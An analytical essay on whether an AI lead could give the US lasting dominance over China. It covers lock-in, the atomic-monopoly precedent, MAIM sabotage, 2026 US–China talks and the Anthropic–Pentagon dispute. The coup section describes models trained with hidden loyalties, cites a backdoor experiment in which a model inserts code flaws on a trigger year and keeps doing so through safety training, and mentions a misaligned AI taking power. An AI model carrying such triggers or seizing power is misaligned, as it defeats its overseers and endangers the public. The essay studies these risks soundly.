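However, nobody knows in advance which demand will be too much. A leader may accept a large loss and then react violently to a small one, out of pride or fear for the regime's survival. Winter-Levy notes that countries have rarely had much success using sanctions and cyber attacks to coerce nuclear-armed opponents on issues those opponents care about. The Soviet Union collapsed only after more than 40 years of rivalry, and Russia kept the nuclear weapons.

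## Whether a temporary lead could be made permanent

A leader can keep coercing a nuclear-armed rival only while it stays ahead. If China were eight months behind and caught up in that time, it could then start refusing American demands. A short lead is far more valuable if the leader can use it to stop its rival from ever catching up.

Researchers call this kind of outcome lock-in. *What is lock in* lists several definitions. Under the simplest, a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel uses a stricter definition, in which a single AGI authority runs the world and its values never change. The United States could lock in its lead over China without running the world, as long as China could never catch up.

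### Three ways to hold a rival back

The leader could attack its rival's AI programme, control the supplies the programme needs, or make the rival accept terms that keep it in second place.

An attack that destroys three months of work delays the rival by about three months. To stop the rival from advancing, the leader would have to repeat the damage every three months, while the rival got better at hiding and protecting its data centres. An attack can also make the rival try harder. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that after Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb.

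Democracies have sometimes attacked other countries' nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China can. The United States did not attack China even before it had nuclear weapons. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson both considered destroying the Chinese nuclear programme, but in September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked.

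Controlling supplies is much less dangerous, and the United States already does it. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) says the latest restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, but it quotes Jensen Huang telling Congress that he believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Alibaba is training its next model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

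The controls therefore encourage China to build a chip industry that would make them useless. In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent says China has ordered few of the best Nvidia chips it can get under licence because it is trying to develop its own, which he thinks are probably many years behind. If he is right, chip controls could stay effective for longer than a few months' lead in models would last. They would still only extend a lead, unless something else happened in the meantime to make it permanent.

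Imposing terms would mean, for example, making China limit its training runs and admit inspectors. China would agree only if it feared the alternative more, so the United States would need to make a convincing threat and keep it convincing for decades. This is difficult for a democracy. If the policy had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each presidential term, it would have a 35 per cent chance of lasting 40 years and a 7 per cent chance of lasting a century. Democracies can sometimes keep a policy for decades, though, as when nine US presidents in a row tried to contain the Soviet Union.

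### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. In those four years Americans proposed or tried all three ways of keeping the monopoly.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, began buying up the world's known uranium during the war, with British help, to control the supply. He thought the Soviet Union had so little good ore that it might need 20 years to build a bomb. But the Soviets mined uranium in Central Asia, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. An American government that expects China to stay dependent on foreign chips could be making a similar mistake.

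Under the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from mining onwards, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans were still armed. The Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out.

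General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. President Truman never adopted either proposal. NSC-68, a secret 1950 policy paper by his officials, rejected a preventive attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because it would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender.

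The small size of the arsenal helps explain the second reason. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None was ready to use, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself force a surrender. Meanwhile the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe.

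Stalin challenged the United States even though it had built the atomic bomb first. In June 1948, while the Americans still had a monopoly on the bomb, he cut the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as an implied nuclear threat, but they were not the modified kind that could carry atomic bombs. It supplied the city by air until Stalin gave up in May 1949. The bomb did not prevent the blockade or end it, although it may have discouraged him from shooting down the supply planes.

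The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than Washington expected. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for it. The Soviet bomb closely copied an American design that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had given to Soviet agents.

The United States could have built bombs faster, but it would still have had to find a hidden programme and fight a war that most Americans didn't want. Later, even a large numerical lead did not bring dominance. In 1960 the United States had about 12 times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, but two years later the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba.

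AI would avoid some of these problems. The United States had only nine bombs a year after its first nuclear test, whereas on the day a company finishes training a new model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. A very capable AI might also find the rival's secret projects, and could help build its own successor.

In other ways Truman's position was easier. His monopoly lasted four years, while recent estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons or working reactor in 1945. China has hundreds of warheads and a large AI industry, so an American president who wanted to stop it would have much less time than Truman and a far more dangerous opponent.

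### When AI enforces the settlement

The best argument for lock-in is that a dominant power with AGI could last much longer than past institutions did. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could remove the sources of instability that ended those institutions, which were foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, new technologies and social changes that favoured new values, and rebellion. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AGI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

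The first of the argument's two main steps is that software can preserve a goal exactly. People reinterpret a constitution after its authors die, but an institution could store the original AI systems and restart them whenever a question arose about what the founders wanted. It could also run several copies and compare their decisions. If each of seven copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong before the next check, the chance of a majority going wrong would be about one in three million.

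The second is that AI could carry out the goal without relying on people. A dictator relies on soldiers to fire on crowds, and they sometimes refuse. AI police would not refuse unless someone had designed them to, and they would not get tired, take bribes or retire. Foreign intervention would stop being a danger once no foreign power was strong enough to intervene.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if companies keep scaling up AI without a collective agreement to slow down. They worry that a small group could entrench itself in those years, because it would no longer need many other people's cooperation. They also suggest that whoever first claims the resources of space might be able to keep them.

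This is a good argument that a country which already dominated the world could continue to do so. It gives much less reason to think that a country eight months ahead could come to dominate. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution with overwhelming support or power, and China would first have to agree to that institution or lose to it. The leader would still have to overcome China's nuclear deterrent before it could make its dominance permanent.

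The AI would also have to be trustworthy. The calculation with seven copies works only if they fail independently, but copies of one model share its flaws. If training had given them a slightly wrong goal, they would all vote for it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November 2026 essay that it is "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

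Other supporters of the idea have been cautious about it. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists lock-in as a weak point in his case and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". At the time he could cite only informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* is a much more careful study, but it is mainly about whether lock-in is technically possible and does not show that anyone would choose it.

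A democracy would have a particular reason not to make its lead permanent. It would have to stop its own future voters from giving the lead up, and an AI that enforced the policy against China would have to enforce it against those voters too. A lead doesn't have to last for millions of years to be worth having, but over a few decades ordinary obstacles such as elections, spies and Chinese chip factories matter more than the durability of software.

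AI enforcement could also help the country that is behind. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, which could support cooperation as well as threats. For instance, the United States and China might jointly build and inspect an AI system that monitored both countries' data centres and shut down any that broke an agreement. A system reliable enough to make American dominance permanent should also be reliable enough to guarantee a truce, and a country that could get such a truce would have less reason to seek dominance.

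### Sabotage before the line is crossed

A country that expected its rival's lead to become permanent would act before that happened. An essay for the Lowy Institute argues that the first country to build AGI would hold a monopoly almost forever, so both governments will race even if they think the technology is unsafe. It calls this the "suicide region" and says a country might launch an unfinished system to get there first. The conclusion follows only if the monopoly would last that long, which the atomic precedent gives us reason to doubt.

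The country that is behind could also sabotage the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this threat could keep the peace. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would start by spying on the project. They could then secretly damage its training runs and, if that failed, attack power plants or bomb the data centres. Since each country would expect this, none would try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are large and hard to protect.

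*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat to attack a rival's AI program is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious threshold for attacking, and intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war.

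Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that the leader is about to build a decisive AI. The rival's spies detect nine in ten real cases, but also raise a false alarm in one of every ten other years. About two-thirds of their alarms would be false, so a rival that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a project that was no immediate danger to it.

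The RAND researcher adds that a country which reached superintelligence before it was attacked could stop the attack, so MAIM gives both sides a reason to hurry. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that covert sabotage requires less certainty than bombing and might have to reach only one training run. Covert sabotage is the most believable part of their proposal, but it would only delay the leader, who could retaliate in the same way.

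In April 2026, RAND published a different proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). It recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and on keeping its options open afterwards, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. To do this, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter its adversaries' new military uses of AI.

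The rideout strategy's main advantage over MAIM is that it does not require anyone to recognise the moment before a breakthrough. It would also make lock-in harder, since a country that can absorb a rival's temporary superiority has time to catch up. But it would fail against a superiority too great to absorb, so it will not reassure someone who thinks a few months' lead in superintelligence would be decisive. It should appeal much more to someone who expects progress to be more continuous, and it would be useful to the United States even if China were ahead.

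### Bargaining while competing

The two countries could also try to agree on limits before either had a decisive advantage, but whichever became stronger could later break its promises. If the United States expected to be far ahead in two years, it could promise now to leave China alone, but China could not enforce that promise once the gap had opened. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that preventive war is most plausible when a country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so each side would struggle to check that the other was keeping the agreement.

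These problems are smaller when the subject is a danger both sides share. Root finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, to his game between the two countries could create conditions for cooperation. The talks that began in September 2026 mostly concern risks of this kind. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. The proposal did not include chip export controls.

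Both governments announced an agreement within a week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical, though Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". The governments agreed to discuss risks and benefits, hold another exchange in or by November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two countries need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

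On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

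Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Xi took a similar position publicly, calling for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times.

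Neither government offered to give up its place in the competition. Bessent said in an interview that the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump announced "joint guardrails" while repeating that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Two weeks later, Beijing was complaining about a "technological iron curtain".

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (roughly, "The US–China AI dialogue begins") gave 27 November as the date of the next session. Three days before it, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026; roughly, "What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"), proposed that the two sides discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be easier to negotiate than a limit on the American lead, because both countries could adopt the same tests without agreeing on which was ahead.

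## Whether a company's success would be a national victory

Trump and Xi can make a deal on AI only if the companies building the technology comply. America's leading AI companies are private, so if one of them built AGI, the US government would not own it, might not be free to use it as it wished, and might not hear about it for months.

### What a country needs from the company

A company's AGI would give its country power over a rival only if five conditions held:

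1. The state has legal authority over the company, so it can direct or limit what the company does with the system.
2. Officials have access to the system and can run it securely on a large scale.
3. The company cooperates by adapting, repairing and improving the system for the state.
4. The company and the state can deny the system to the rival.
5. Public agencies have the capacity to use it, including trained staff, money and suitable equipment.

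Authority can only partly make up for a lack of cooperation. A court could order a company to hand over a model's weights, but not compel the researchers who trained it to keep having good ideas. If they resigned, a competitor might surpass the government's model within months.

A country can still gain a great deal when some of the conditions fail. If an American company sold the whole world an AI that made drugs cheaper to develop, the United States would benefit without gaining an advantage over China.

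### The bomb and the transistor

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, and the government paid for it, but private companies did much of the work. DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. In 1946 Congress gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's plutonium and enriched uranium.

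John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first transistor in December 1947 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. The company showed it to the armed forces before announcing it, and they chose not to classify it. In 1952 AT&T's manufacturing arm taught engineers from about 40 companies how to make transistors, charging each company $25,000 for a licence. A small Tokyo firm signed up the following year, began selling transistor radios in 1955, and later renamed itself Sony. AT&T had a reason to share the technology widely, because the Justice Department was suing it for monopolising telephone equipment.

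| Condition | Atomic bomb | Transistor |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The government owned the plants and the product | The government could sue AT&T or classify its work, but did not run it |
| Access | The armed forces held the bombs | The armed forces were early and large customers |
| Cooperation | Companies and scientists joined a war effort | Bell Labs did military research under contract |
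| Denial | Lasted until the Soviet test of 1949 | Export controls covered the Soviet bloc, but allies could buy licences |
| Public capacity | The Army had bombers and trained crews | Missile and computer programmes put transistors to use |

The bomb met all five conditions for four years but did not bring dominance. The transistor never gave the United States a monopoly, but American companies led the industry for decades. Open licensing of the transistor helped them as well as Sony. Texas Instruments, another licensee, produced the first integrated circuit, with several components on one chip, in 1958. But by 1986 Japanese companies were selling more chips worldwide than American ones, so inventing the transistor did not determine who would profit from it.

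AI companies usually sell the use of a model without teaching customers how to build one. Washington could therefore have an American AI company cut off a foreign customer within hours, although the customer might already have trained its own model on the American model's answers. Washington had no such option with the transistor, because AT&T could not take back what it had taught Sony.

### American companies in 2026

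Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models in most of the world, though not in China, so much of the economic gain goes abroad.

Companies restrict their best hacking models more tightly. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic's Claude enters the US government cloud and finds 129,000 flaws") reports that Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 to US public-sector security teams that pass its checks, through a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for sensitive work. In an earlier pilot, one analyst at the contractor Booz Allen took 12 days to review eight systems, work that used to take a larger team months. Organisations in the pilot reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months, but Anthropic has not published how many they repaired. Anthropic expects a shortage of people to verify flaws and approve repairs, so some agencies may have access to the model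 but too few staff to benefit from it.

The Defense Department has had a much worse experience with Anthropic. The two signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That September, the department insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. In a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that current AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

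In late February and early March 2026, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. These measures led to two court cases with opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's evidence "slim" and found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security tasks, according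 to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a company does, whatever its motives.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but other agencies can still use it.

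The Department of Defense has not had to do without AI. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described its plans to switch to other suppliers. Those suppliers also set conditions. *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its defence contracts forbid using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. But a buyer with several suppliers can reject the terms it dislikes most.

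In a winner-take-all race, the winning company would have no comparable competitor. If the Pentagon could not agree on terms with that company, it would have to use weaker AI or force the company to comply. A company's success is therefore least likely to be a national victory if the race is winner-take-all, which is also when the prize would be largest.

It is hard to say who should set the terms. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of mission-critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. A commander does need to know before a battle whether the software will refuse an order. Anthropic accepts that the military must make operational decisions, but says its two exceptions concern broad areas of use. I think its best argument is that lawmakers wrote the surveillance laws before AI could read everyone's data at once, so "lawful"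 may permit more than voters realise.

Washington's newest agreement with AI companies leaves most of this unresolved. On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of them gives the government access to a model or the power to direct a company. The accord is legally unenforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump said at the event that there would probably be no second place, but nothing in the accord would transfer a company's lead to the government.

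Five days later he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the federal government should play. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not do AI research and quotes Clayton as saying "The risk of not being first is high." One member, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, in remarks reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

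### China's power over its companies

Beijing has much more legal authority. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. Developers must register public chatbots and assess their security before release. The state can also gain influence by buying small stakes in companies. A state-backed investor holds 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appoints one of its three directors. In November 2020 regulators stopped the record share sale of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to begin. No Chinese AI company could expect to sue the armed forces and win, as Anthropic did in California.

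But authority does not guarantee the other conditions. Officials can demand a breakthrough only if they know about it, and founders who expect the state to seize their best work have less reason to do it in China. Chinese companies also give away the weights of many of their best models, so rivals can use them too. Beijing tolerates this as long as it helps Chinese AI spread abroad, and could probably stop it quickly if a model seemed to offer a decisive advantage. China therefore has a better claim to its companies' successes than the United States does, but it has fewer chips to put them to use.

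### Ways to close the gap

Washington's mildest option is to be a better customer. Contracts preserve competition, and companies cooperate more willingly when they have agreed to the terms. But the Pentagon's money gives it little leverage over companies this rich. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (roughly, "The conflict between the Pentagon and the company that develops Claude"). That is about 400 times the value of its 2025 Pentagon contract.

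Congress could require companies to let the government test powerful models before release, or even before using them internally. The National Security Agency already runs voluntary tests under an executive order of June 2026. If testing were compulsory, officials would learn which powerful models exist, which they need to know before they can use or restrict them, but they would not gain control of those models. Compulsory testing would also cause delays and create another place from which spies could steal a model.

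The government could instead buy shares, as it did in August 2025 when it took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. The public would then receive part of the profits, but the government would be regulating a company while profiting from its growth.

Emergency powers work faster. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies give priority to defence orders. It is better suited to ordering what a company already provides, such as computing services, than to making it retrain a model without its restrictions, which a company would certainly challenge. In February Amodei complained that the Pentagon had threatened both to use the act and to label Anthropic a risk, which would treat Claude as essential and dangerous at once. Courts may defer to the president in wartime. When the Washington appeals court refused in April to suspend Anthropic's designation as a risk,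 it stressed the country's active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

Nationalisation would give the state ownership as well as authority. Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge of AGI development in some form, because he thinks start-ups cannot keep out Chinese spies and cannot be trusted with a decisive weapon. A national project could also pool the chips now divided among competing companies, and could slow down for safety without a domestic rival overtaking it.

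However, nationalization would end the competition that produced the lead, and many researchers might leave. It would also be expensive, because the Constitution requires fair compensation. Press estimates of Anthropic's value in November ranged from about $1.3 trillion to nearly $2 trillion. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, so buying Anthropic alone could cost more than 30 times as much. China might respond with a national project of its own.

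I think compulsory testing is the best of these options to start with, because officials can't use the stronger ones sensibly until they know what the companies have built. Nationalisation makes sense only if a decisive advantage is likely and close.

### When a few people control the AI

A government that took over the companies would remove one danger and increase another. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group, or even one person, could illegally seize power in an established democracy. AI could make this easier by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues describe three main dangers:

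- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside a company could train a model to serve him in secret, then wait for the army and the civil service to adopt it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use vast numbers of copies to plan, hack and design weapons.

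There is some experimental evidence that AI models could have secret loyalties. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A loyalty to one person would be more complicated, but the experiment shows that a model can behave well in training and still have a hidden trigger.

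A company has no army, so to stage a coup its leaders would probably first need the state to adopt their AI. A president already commands the armed forces and would only need to make them obey unlawful orders. Nationalisation would therefore make a coup by executives harder and a coup by the president easier.

Sceptics can point out that current AI can't replace an army, which gives a country time to prepare. They can also argue that rival companies and state governments with similar AI could resist a coup, but this holds only while no group is far ahead. A decisive lead over China would therefore be dangerous at home if one group controlled it.

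Davidson and colleagues want companies and governments to agree on rules that stop AI from helping with a coup, to let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and to give several institutions access to the most advanced systems. These precautions conflict with some of the five conditions. For example, a single secret project under the president would do well on authority, access and denial, but it would be close to the worst arrangement for preventing a coup.

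By refusing to help with mass surveillance, Anthropic acts as a check on the president. But a company that can train restrictions into the army's AI could also train in something worse, so the appeals court's worry is reasonable even if Anthropic's two restrictions are good.

A coup attempt might also fail in a way that benefits neither side. One commenter on the article argues that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and could not easily use other people to control it. A misaligned AI might then take power for itself.

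### Who would share the gains

Even if nobody seized power, most citizens might gain little from their country's victory. Amadori and colleagues question whether a state that won the race would stay stable internally, and one reason for doubt is that workers can become poorer even as the economy grows. Suppose AI raises a country's output from 100 to 150, while workers' share of it falls from 60 to 35 per cent. Their total income falls from 60 to 52.5, while capital owners' income rises from 40 to 97.5.

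Many Americans own some shares, but the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares held by households. Some owners are also foreign, such as the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar, which invested in Anthropic before it listed. But everyone could benefit from cheaper goods and better medicine, including people who own no shares.

The government would have to change its taxes to share the gains more widely. More than four-fifths of federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, which fall largely on wages. If wages dropped, the government could have less money just as more people needed help, unless it taxed profits more heavily or owned part of the companies. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and a national fund holding shares in AI companies could do the same. But voters would have to secure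 such a fund while the government and the companies still needed something from them, such as their labour.
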